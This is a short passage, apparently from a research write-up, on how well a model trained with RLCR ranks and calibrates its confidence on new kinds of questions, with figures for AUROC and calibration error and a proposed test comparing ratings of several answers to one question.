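RLCR probably taught the model more than a table of HotpotQA question types. Such a table would be useless for arithmetic, yet RLCR's AUROC was 0.68 on the other question sets, almost the same as on HotpotQA. The model may have learned how hard questions are for language models in general, or it may have learned to spot signs of trouble in its own reasoning, which it writes before giving a rating.

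Researchers could test whether a trained model's ratings reflect the answers or only the difficulty of the questions by having it rate several different answers it gave to the same question. Difficulty is then constant, so if the model rates the right answers higher, it must be using the answers or the reasoning behind them.

A developer who moves a trained model to a new kind of question can expect its ranking of answers to hold up better than its calibration. RLCR's ranking was almost as good on new subjects, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking improved while its calibration got worse.
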